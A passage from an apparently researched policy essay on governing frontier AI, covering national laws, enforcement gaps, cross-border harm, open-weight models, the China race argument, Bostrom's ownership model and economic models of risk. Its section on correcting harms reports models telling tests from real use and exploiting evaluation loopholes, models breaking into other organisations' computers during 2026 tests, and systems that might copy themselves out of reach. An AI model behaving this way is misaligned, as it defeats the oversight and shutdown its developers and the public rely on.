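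Separate parts of the act impose duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready in time. The delay supports the criticism that legislators regulate before they know how, but it also shows that a legislature can correct such a mistake before the rule does much harm.

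The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. It relies on existing regulators and on a government institute that tests models by agreement with their developers. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public, but its tests focus heavily on what the chatbot may say.

National laws differ less than they appear to, at least outside China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt safety frameworks and publish them. The disagreement is mostly about what should happen when a framework is poor or a company ignores it.

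### Whether governments can enforce the rules

A law that only requires companies to publish a framework needs few officials to enforce it, because anyone can check a company's website. Checking whether the company follows its framework is much harder. In California, companies report incidents to the state's emergency services agency, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York's office did not yet have a name when Davis Polk described the state's act. Both offices will have to compete with AI companies for staff.

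Auditors can supply some of the expertise, but they need ways to measure risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which also relies on audits and tests for severe risk, depends on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers depend on such methods too. If a government passed such a law without funding research on testing, it would get reports that look thorough but contain little useful information.

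Officials' limited access to models is another weakness. The state laws give them no general right to test a model. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers access to a developer's staff, records and systems, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time. But the department would learn about the models mainly from verifiers whom the developers had chosen and paid. The European Commission has the power to examine a model directly, a useful check that the American bill lacks.

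The fines are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 53 minutes of revenue.

| Penalty for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
| FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 0.3% |
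| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act, maximum for a general-purpose model | $300 million | 3% |

If following its own framework would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $200 million in sales, only the last two penalties would be large enough to change its decision, and then only if it expected to be caught. Defenders of the state laws can reply that a finding that a company broke its safety promises would also help anyone suing it for negligence and could frighten investors. This is a fair point about a company that is about to go public, but most of the deterrence would then come from the courts and the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, individuals who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

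The hardest problem may be that laws take effect too slowly. In Gan's scenario of three racing developers, the whole takeoff lasts no more than a year and a half. New York's act will take effect a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and Illinois's audits will start a year and a half after Pritzker signed the bill. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers up to a year to hire a verifier after the first one is licensed. Those periods add up to about a year and a half, not counting the time needed to license the first verifier.

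Updating the rules is also slow. From January 2027 a California agency must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature then has to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower them. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with a third of the computing power, officials could not adjust the threshold to cover that model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models, as the United States does in insurance and finance. Such a rule would not become obsolete with each new training method, though it could miss a small company that made a sudden breakthrough.

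New York can act more quickly because it can write rules without new legislation. An emergency order would be quicker still, since it could take effect the day an official signed it. But someone would have to notice the danger first, and until licensed verifiers were at work, the Commerce Department would depend mostly on the developer's own reports, employees willing to speak, and what its testers had learned from models that companies chose to share.

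## Whether national law can reach harms that cross borders

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop an American developer's model, but it would have no force in China. Harm from AI crosses borders easily. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. Each country therefore depends partly on other countries' rules to protect its people.

### What a government leaves out

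Governments answer mainly to their own citizens. Suppose a country bears a share *s* of the worldwide harm from AI, and one more step in tightening its rules would cost it *C* and prevent harm *H* across the world. A government that counts only losses at home takes the step if

*C* < *sH*

A country that counts only the harm within its own borders stops tightening its rules when the next step would cost as much as *s* times *H*, where *H* is the harm that step would prevent worldwide and *s* is the share of that harm that would fall within the country. The world as a whole would gain from further tightening until the cost of the next step equalled *H*.

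For economic harm, the American share is probably about a quarter. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the United States at 26% of world output. With *s* at one quarter, three possible rules might look like this:

| Rule | Cost to the country | Harm prevented worldwide | Harm prevented at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $1 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
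| Outside tests before release | $5 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| A delay for the riskiest models | $10 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion |

The government would require the reports and the tests but reject the delay, because the delay would cost it $10 billion and save its own people $6 billion. The world would miss a net gain of $14 billion.

Even a government that ignores harm abroad has reason to adopt a strict rule when the harm it prevents at home exceeds its cost. Suppose the delay made a pandemic costing the world $10 trillion one percentage point less likely. It would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. With *s*, the share of harm that falls at home, at one quarter, $25 billion of that would be domestic, and the government would choose the delay out of self-interest if it cost less than that. At this value of *s*, self-interest is enough to justify any rule that prevents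 harm worth more than four times its cost. This strengthens the case for national law, since the rules that matter most for catastrophic harm may well meet that condition.

However, a country's share of the harm can be much smaller. The United States has only 4.2% of the world's people, so if its officials counted lives instead of dollars, a rule would have to prevent worldwide harm worth about 24 times its cost to be justified domestically. For a country with 0.5% of the world's output, the figure is 200 times. A developer looking for lenient rules needs only one such country.

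A government can also ignore the harm its rules do to foreigners. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad. An American rule that delayed a useful model would hurt them too, so national law could be too strict for the world as well as too lax. Washington has some reason to consider foreign customers because they pay American companies, but it has less reason to consider a foreign hospital that buys nothing from them.

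### Exported harm, relocation and open weights

A hospital attacked with a foreign AI model can sue the developer in local courts. If the developer has customers or property in that country, the court can probably make it pay. Otherwise the hospital needs help from the developer's country, which may refuse. After the Bhopal disaster, victims sued Union Carbide in the United States, but in 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million, although India had sought more than $3 billion. Regulators in the hospital's country could ban sales of the model, but that wouldn't stop an attacker using it from another country.

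Companies can also move, or threaten to. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but the company stayed. As with the American state laws, a developer could escape the Act only by giving up its customers there, and Europe is a large market. A limit on the computing power used for training is easier to escape if it applies only within the country, because a developer can train the model in a foreign data centre. Users can move even more easily, since a criminal blocked by one developer can open an account with another in minutes.

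Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it, copy it and remove its safeguards. A government can punish a company for publishing the weights and order websites to take them down, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models are close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has not steadily shrunk. It was 71 days when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for China's DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private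 models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

The gap is wider for cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, performs about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue.

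A national rule on closed models therefore delays misuse. Suppose a safeguard on a new closed model would prevent $50 million of damage to hospitals in a year. If criminals can download an equally capable model after six and a half months, the safeguard prevents only about $27 million, which is still far more than the $2 million it might cost. As long as the lag lasts, safeguards on each new generation would also keep criminals about half a year behind the hospitals' defenders, who can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. The delay helps less with pathogens, because half a year is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

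### The argument from China

Many opponents of strict AI rules say the rules would give China the lead. If American rules delayed every model by three months while China's developers carried on, the most capable models might soon come from companies outside American law. In that case, the rules would have slowed American developers and made the United States less safe. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."

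Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and argues that it depends on three false premises.

The first is that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that rivals catch up within months. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Rivals catch up because researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and training becomes cheaper.

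This is a good reply to anyone who hopes for permanent dominance, but a short lead can also be a reason to hurry. If China is about 93 days behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. That might matter little in ordinary commerce, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up AI research. Scores from 2024 and 2025 cannot show which situation the two countries are in.

The next premise is that rules slow developers down substantially. Abiri points out that Chinese developers face rules too, and that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot by about six months. Later approvals came faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. In Britain, a scheme that let financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. That evidence is weaker, because the scheme was designed to help companies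 enter a market, not to hold back a dangerous model. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing an estimate that American banking reforms raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Finally, the argument assumes that being first without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks it makes the country less secure, because without rules, cheap models flood it with disinformation, small groups gain help with biological weapons, and governments rush to deploy systems they cannot control. He adds that the rival gets similar abilities a few months later anyway. This is a persuasive case against dropping all safeguards, but few defenders of light regulation propose that. It is less useful to an official deciding whether to adopt one costly safeguard that China lacks.

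In the earlier example, a delay that prevents a pandemic costs $10 billion and saves $25 billion at home. Officials will still reject it if they think falling behind China would cost the country more than another $15 billion. That extra cost would largely vanish if China adopted the same delay. The risk of falling behind China is therefore a weak argument against an occasional report to an agency and a much stronger one against a limit on speed. Even then, it is at least as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as a reason to have no limit.

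"China's lead" can also mean a lead in cheaper open models rather than in frontier models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these open ones. Weaker safety rules would do little to make an expensive closed model as cheap as one that customers can download.

### Why Washington rejected global governance

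In February 2026 the United States formally set itself against international supervision of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He gave several reasons:

- Bureaucracies and central control would slow the adoption of AI, and power that officials gain in the name of safety could serve tyranny.
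- People's needs differ, so governance must be local.
- A focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.
- International efforts are often either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination.

He offered American technology instead, which countries could buy and run under their own laws.

The case for local rules applies Hayek's argument about local knowledge to countries, and it has the same limit. India and the United States may reasonably want different rules for AI in schools and courts, but an engineered pathogen would threaten both in the same way. The warning that a world regulator could become tyrannical deserves more weight, because people who disliked it could not vote it out or move beyond its reach. But two governments can agree to limit a specific danger without creating such a regulator.

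In practice Washington has been more flexible. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, it joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the previous year's. In September President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that talks on AI would begin by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but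 it does not limit either country's models.

### How national laws could still be enough

Defenders of national law can point out that nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so good laws in those two countries would cover most of the danger at its source. A treaty among nearly 200 countries would cover few additional developers.

The rules of large markets also spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* because companies around the world follow European standards. It happens when a market is too large for companies to abandon, its regulators are capable and strict, the people they protect cannot easily move elsewhere, and making a separate version for that market costs more than following the strict rule everywhere. A carmaker, for example, may build one engine for all its customers.

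Some AI rules should spread in this way. When a developer tests a model to meet European rules, users elsewhere benefit from the same tests, and anyone in the world can read a published safety report. Other rules would stay local because developers can easily offer different versions in different places. In 2024 Meta released an open-weight model that could handle images but withheld it from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules. The effect is weakest on developers that give their weights away and want no European customers, who may also pose the greatest danger, because they lose little by ignoring EU rules.

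Countries could also act in parallel without any agreement. China's leaders would be no more likely than America's to survive an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI, and a government that expects to suffer severely has its own reason to restrain its developers. But parallel restraint requires both governments to take the danger seriously and to have some way of knowing that the other is not continuing in secret. Talks and inspections could provide that knowledge. Governments would still enforce restraint through national law, but they would no longer rely on it alone.

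### Open Global Investment

Bostrom has written the most developed defence of leaving advanced AI to companies under a national framework. It concerns the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Bostrom describes it as close to the status quo. He offers it for comparison with other plans, without great confidence that it is the best. The model has five elements:

1. **Wide ownership.** Individuals, funds and governments around the world can buy shares, and this includes rivals of the host country. In Bostrom's illustration, one country might own up to 20% of a company.
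2. **Protection from seizure.** The host government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep some data centres abroad to make seizure harder.
3. **Stronger corporate governance.** The board might meet more often than usual and have its own means of overseeing the company.
4. **A government framework.** The host country sets safety standards and can block a product or halt development. It could also form a partnership with the company.
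5. **International agreements.** Countries add as many as they want and can achieve.

The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't favour either version. Several companies would be closer to the present situation. A single company could pause at a dangerous moment without a close rival overtaking it, but the government might have to suppress its competitors, so that version is not an argument for competitive markets.

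Bostrom argues mainly that people already understand and respect property rights. If influential people in many countries own shares in an AI company, they have a reason to oppose its seizure, and rival countries have a little less reason to build a competitor or sabotage the company. Wide ownership could also reduce the neglect of harm to foreigners. A fund with investments in fifty countries loses money when an AI disaster strikes any of them, so it might vote for more caution than the host government requires. This works only if shares carry real voting power, and Anthropic's planned public shares would carry very little.

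The paper compares the model with a national Manhattan Project, a joint project like CERN, and a joint project like Intelsat. Intelsat was a consortium of countries that built a satellite network, and each member's share of the votes was roughly proportional to its investment and use.

| | Open Global Investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Investors worldwide | One government | Member governments | Member governments |
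| Main source of money | Private investors | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Governments expecting a return |
| Main attraction | Uses existing companies and law | Direct state control | Shares control among countries | Rewards countries for investing |
| Main weakness | Gives the rich more influence | Excludes 95.8% of the world's people | Slow to set up and hard to keep secure | Gives private elites no stake in protecting it |

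None of the four would by itself prevent rival projects. The Soviet Union, for instance, built its own satellite network alongside Intelsat.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that the model is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while an American state project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small and concerns only who gains, while people without shares would bear the risks under either plan.

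Treaties could give foreigners a claim on an international project, but in the August 2025 version of his paper Bostrom argues that property rights are safer. During the Second World War the United States promised Britain continued cooperation on atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress cut Britain off. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property. This is a strong argument that property rights would protect foreigners' money, but a weaker one that they would protect access, because a government can leave foreigners their shares and still refuse to sell them the technology. Bostrom accepts that the host government might refuse, and that China would probably continue its own projects.

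One reader objected that Bostrom's governance model amounted to letting companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that it gives both the company and the host government a veto, whereas a state project has only one. The second veto is valuable, but the host government counts only its own country's share of the harm. Other countries can ban a product at home, use diplomacy or vote their shares in the company, but none of these reliably stops a dangerous AI model from being built.

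Wei Dai, whose criticism appears in a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom answered that society should not confiscate what people earned under existing rules, but could tax very large gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Such a tax would share out the gains, but it would not make anyone pay for the risk in advance, as liability or insurance might.

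Another reader doubted that China could protect foreign investors. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is a fair defense of an ideal, but a weak answer for anyone relying on the model to calm a rivalry in which China is the other main competitor. He told those who want to stop AGI altogether that the model is not meant for that purpose, and that he thinks aligned AI is more likely than a shutdown.

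Two of the five elements also conflict, because data centres abroad protect investors from the host government but make it harder for that government to halt an unsafe training run. Bostrom would even let a group of foreign governments switch off the company's American data centres if the US government broke its promises. The same power could enforce a shared safety limit, but only if the governments had first agreed on one.

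The model also gives weaker support to light-touch regulation than it first appears to. Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI advances suddenly, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company. He leaves the content of the safety rules to others and allows for arms control treaties and a shared international framework. Someone could accept all five elements of the model and still believe that national law needs substantial support from other countries.

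## Whether harms can be corrected after they appear

Slow rule-making matters less if people can repair harm from AI after it appears and stop it from happening again. Markets and courts mostly respond to harm after it occurs. Customers leave a supplier that has failed them, and courts rule on losses people have already suffered.

An early failure must have four features for this to work well. It has to be small enough to survive and visible enough for somebody to notice. It must also be attributable, so that investigators can trace it to a product and a company, and reversible, so that the victims can recover and the company can withdraw whatever caused it. AI harms differ greatly in these respects:

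| | Small at first | Visible | Attributable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes | Mainly in statistics | Yes | Mostly |
| Wave of cyberattacks | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Computer systems yes, stolen data no |
| Engineered pathogen | Probably not | Often only once it has spread | With difficulty | No |
| Loss of control of an AI system | So far | Unless the system hides it | Usually | While people can still shut it down |

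General law can handle a biased hiring tool if somebody collects figures on whom it rejects. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, but the employer's records may show that the tool turns down women twice as often as men. The employer can then switch it off and compensate the people it rejected.

A hospital usually notices quickly when an attacker has locked its files, and it can restore them from a backup, but it cannot take back stolen patient records. Each attack also reveals a weakness that other hospitals can fix, so defenders can learn from a wave of attacks if they make repairs faster than attackers find new targets.

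With an engineered pathogen, the first failure could be the catastrophe, and no court could make the company responsible pay for it.

Loss of control is the hardest harm to classify as correctable or not. When AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026, the damage was limited, and the developers traced the incidents and changed their systems. Later failures may be harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A system that copied itself to computers its developer did not control would also be much harder to shut down.

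### When to wait and learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculated how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might do irreversible damage. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have very harmful uses, society will want every sector to switch back, but some will be unable to. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that pupils learn less with them. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

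If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O* / (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N* / (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed expression is what a sector that cannot switch back would lose from then on, where *d* is the damage as a multiple of output and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

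In the paper's example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a disaster would occur after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

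A better technology should spread more slowly because damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm to the sectors stuck with it. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

Private firms adopt too fast if they ignore part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of it, so a firm that would do damage of 4 acts as if it were 2. Their formulas give these shares of sectors using the new technology:

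| Years | Best for society, 2.6% growth | Chosen by firms, 2.6% growth | Best for society, 3.8% growth | Chosen by firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

A tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore would correct this. For a firm that counts damage of 4 as 2, the tax would start at about 71% of its output with the new technology, if that technology grows by 2.6%. Alternatively, the government could let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology freely and ban it in the others until a set date. Officials would need only a rough idea of which sectors could do the most damage, but a temporary ban is not light-touch regulation.

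Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns as much about the danger by waiting as by using the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as Thierer argues, they learn little from a long wait, and a few sectors should try the technology early. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this. They also find that when damage is small compared with output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, so the case for delay does not apply to most ordinary uses of AI.

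The economist Joshua Gans found that measures applied after the harm, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. His argument is good for the hiring tool, whose maker can pay for the harm, but much weaker for damage that nobody could pay for or undo.

### How much risk faster growth can justify

If a harm is irreversible, society has to decide in advance how much risk of it to accept. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered the extreme case, in which AI makes everyone much richer but might kill them all. In the first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by a rate *g* each year and has a probability δ of causing extinction each year. It should continue until

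*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5, and society should not run the AI at all.

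How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

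With γ at 2, wellbeing in this model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is 1 for the average American today. Unlimited wealth would raise that person's wellbeing only from 6 to 7, and few people would risk their lives for that gain.

Longer lives are worth much more. In Jones's second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start and then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the largest risks worth taking:

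| Curvature of utility (γ) | AI brings only growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The model behind the 29% compares using AI now with never using it, so the figure doesn't show that advanced AI should be built quickly. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much the risk must fall to justify waiting. Suppose γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and the risk is 10%. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk to about 9.5%. Useful safety research could plausibly achieve that in a year, but a delay for paperwork might not.

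A market cannot give each person the level of risk they want, because everyone faces the same risk of extinction. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. A developer that goes ahead decides for both of them. The numbers in these models are illustrative. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but many people would consider it worse and accept less risk.

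### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be much more time to correct mistakes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. A developer may produce a better model in months, but a hospital still has to buy it, test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for its errors. People can discover many failures during that time.

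Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and think people will stay in control and supervising AI will become a larger part of many jobs. They present this as the most likely course, not a certainty. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few companies could worsen inequality, one of the problems they expect a normal technology to cause.

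They would rather build *resilience*, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Resilience makes more harms correctable. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover data that an attack would otherwise have destroyed permanently. Resilience also helps protect against models that no government controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that trying to stop dangerous models from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which supports this argument.

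In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. If AI designs new drugs very quickly, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. They would look for ways to speed up the trials without making them less safe, rather than relax because of the delay. They regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

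This argument against heavy restrictions on developers still leaves a role for government. A hospital has its own reasons to pay for backups, but much less reason to pay for monitoring new diseases or keeping spare vaccine factories, which protect everyone. Governments would have to fund most of that. According to the 2026 essay, they have been reluctant to, partly because imposing rules on a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large.

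### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Cyberattacks are an early test of this view. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for security testing with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones.

Some of the details support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities that were previously out of reach. Ordinary precautions therefore still help, though organisations that neglect them have less room for error. AI also helps defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the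 Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

But the attacks also expose a weakness in the argument about slow adoption. A hospital has to test new software and train its staff, while a criminal can use a new model the day it appears and does not care if it sometimes fails. Slow adoption by organisations can therefore help attackers, at least until defenders catch up. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years.

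Resilience has not developed by itself either. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says that "tech on the cheap" left British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. Market incentives were weak even though they should have worked fairly well here, since many of these organisations stood to bear much of the loss themselves. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

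Evidence on the wider pace of change is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that people had adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems weekly. Adoption probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, however. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This suggests that people still limit the pace of research, but newer models could quickly overturn the result, and the group plans to repeat the test.

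The view of AI as a normal technology therefore seems sound for hiring tools and most business uses. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where the outcome depends on how quickly defenders fix vulnerabilities. It is least reassuring about pathogens, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities overnight the way a software company can patch millions of computers.

### Preparing to act

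Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course between waiting for harm and restricting AI in advance. A government would avoid heavy rules for now but immediately start building the ability to write and enforce them. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will eventually make some government oversight necessary, and that competent agencies take years to build.

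Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do $60 billion of harm a year, and that an unprepared government would need a year to respond while a prepared one would need a month. If the danger is real, preparation reduces the harm from $60 billion to $5 billion. Given the 10% chance, preparation is worth up to $5.5 billion, even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

Winter and Bullock go further and would accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That argument could justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help a government choose one. But their main point is sound, because taxpayers bear most of the cost and innovation is barely affected. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour some preparation now, although they are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI or how severe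 the risks will be.

Most of what Winter and Bullock propose counts as light-touch regulation, because developers could still release models without permission:

| Measure | What it requires of developers | Light touch? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, reporting and audits | Share information and admit auditors | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Don't punish staff who report dangers to officials | Yes |
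| More government experts and better government testing | Nothing, if testing stays voluntary | Yes |
| Federal security standards for model weights | Nothing, unless they want federal grants or contracts | Yes |
| Rules that start when a set danger appears | Nothing at first, then whatever the rule demands | Only until the danger appears |

They would also let an agency decide which models count as frontier models. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature, but the agency would also have had more power over the industry.

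Compulsory testing would demand more of developers. Winter and Bullock regret that Congress has not taken seriously proposals for federal testing, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Under that bill, developers could release an advanced AI system only if they took part in a federal evaluation programme and supplied the required information. The bill stops short of licensing because release would depend on taking part, not on the results.

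Critics worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or against its enemies. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They think the US government's treatment of Anthropic shows how officials can abuse powers meant for real emergencies. They rely instead on oversight by elected officials, and suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

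This makes the plan safer but leaves a serious gap. An agency could find that a model was dangerous and still have no legal power to stop it. Congress would then have to act, and in 2023 it passed only 27 bills that became law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fill the gap, though they go beyond light-touch regulation.

Even with that power, officials might learn of a danger too late. If the first sign were a disease outbreak, a well-prepared government could respond faster, but it could no longer prevent the release of the model or the pathogen.

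## Whether AI markets stay competitive and firms stay accountable

Even when people notice a harm in time, the developer responsible may refuse to correct it. Customers can put pressure on a developer only if they can switch to another supplier, and a government can do so only if the company has not become too powerful to discipline.

### How concentrated the industry is

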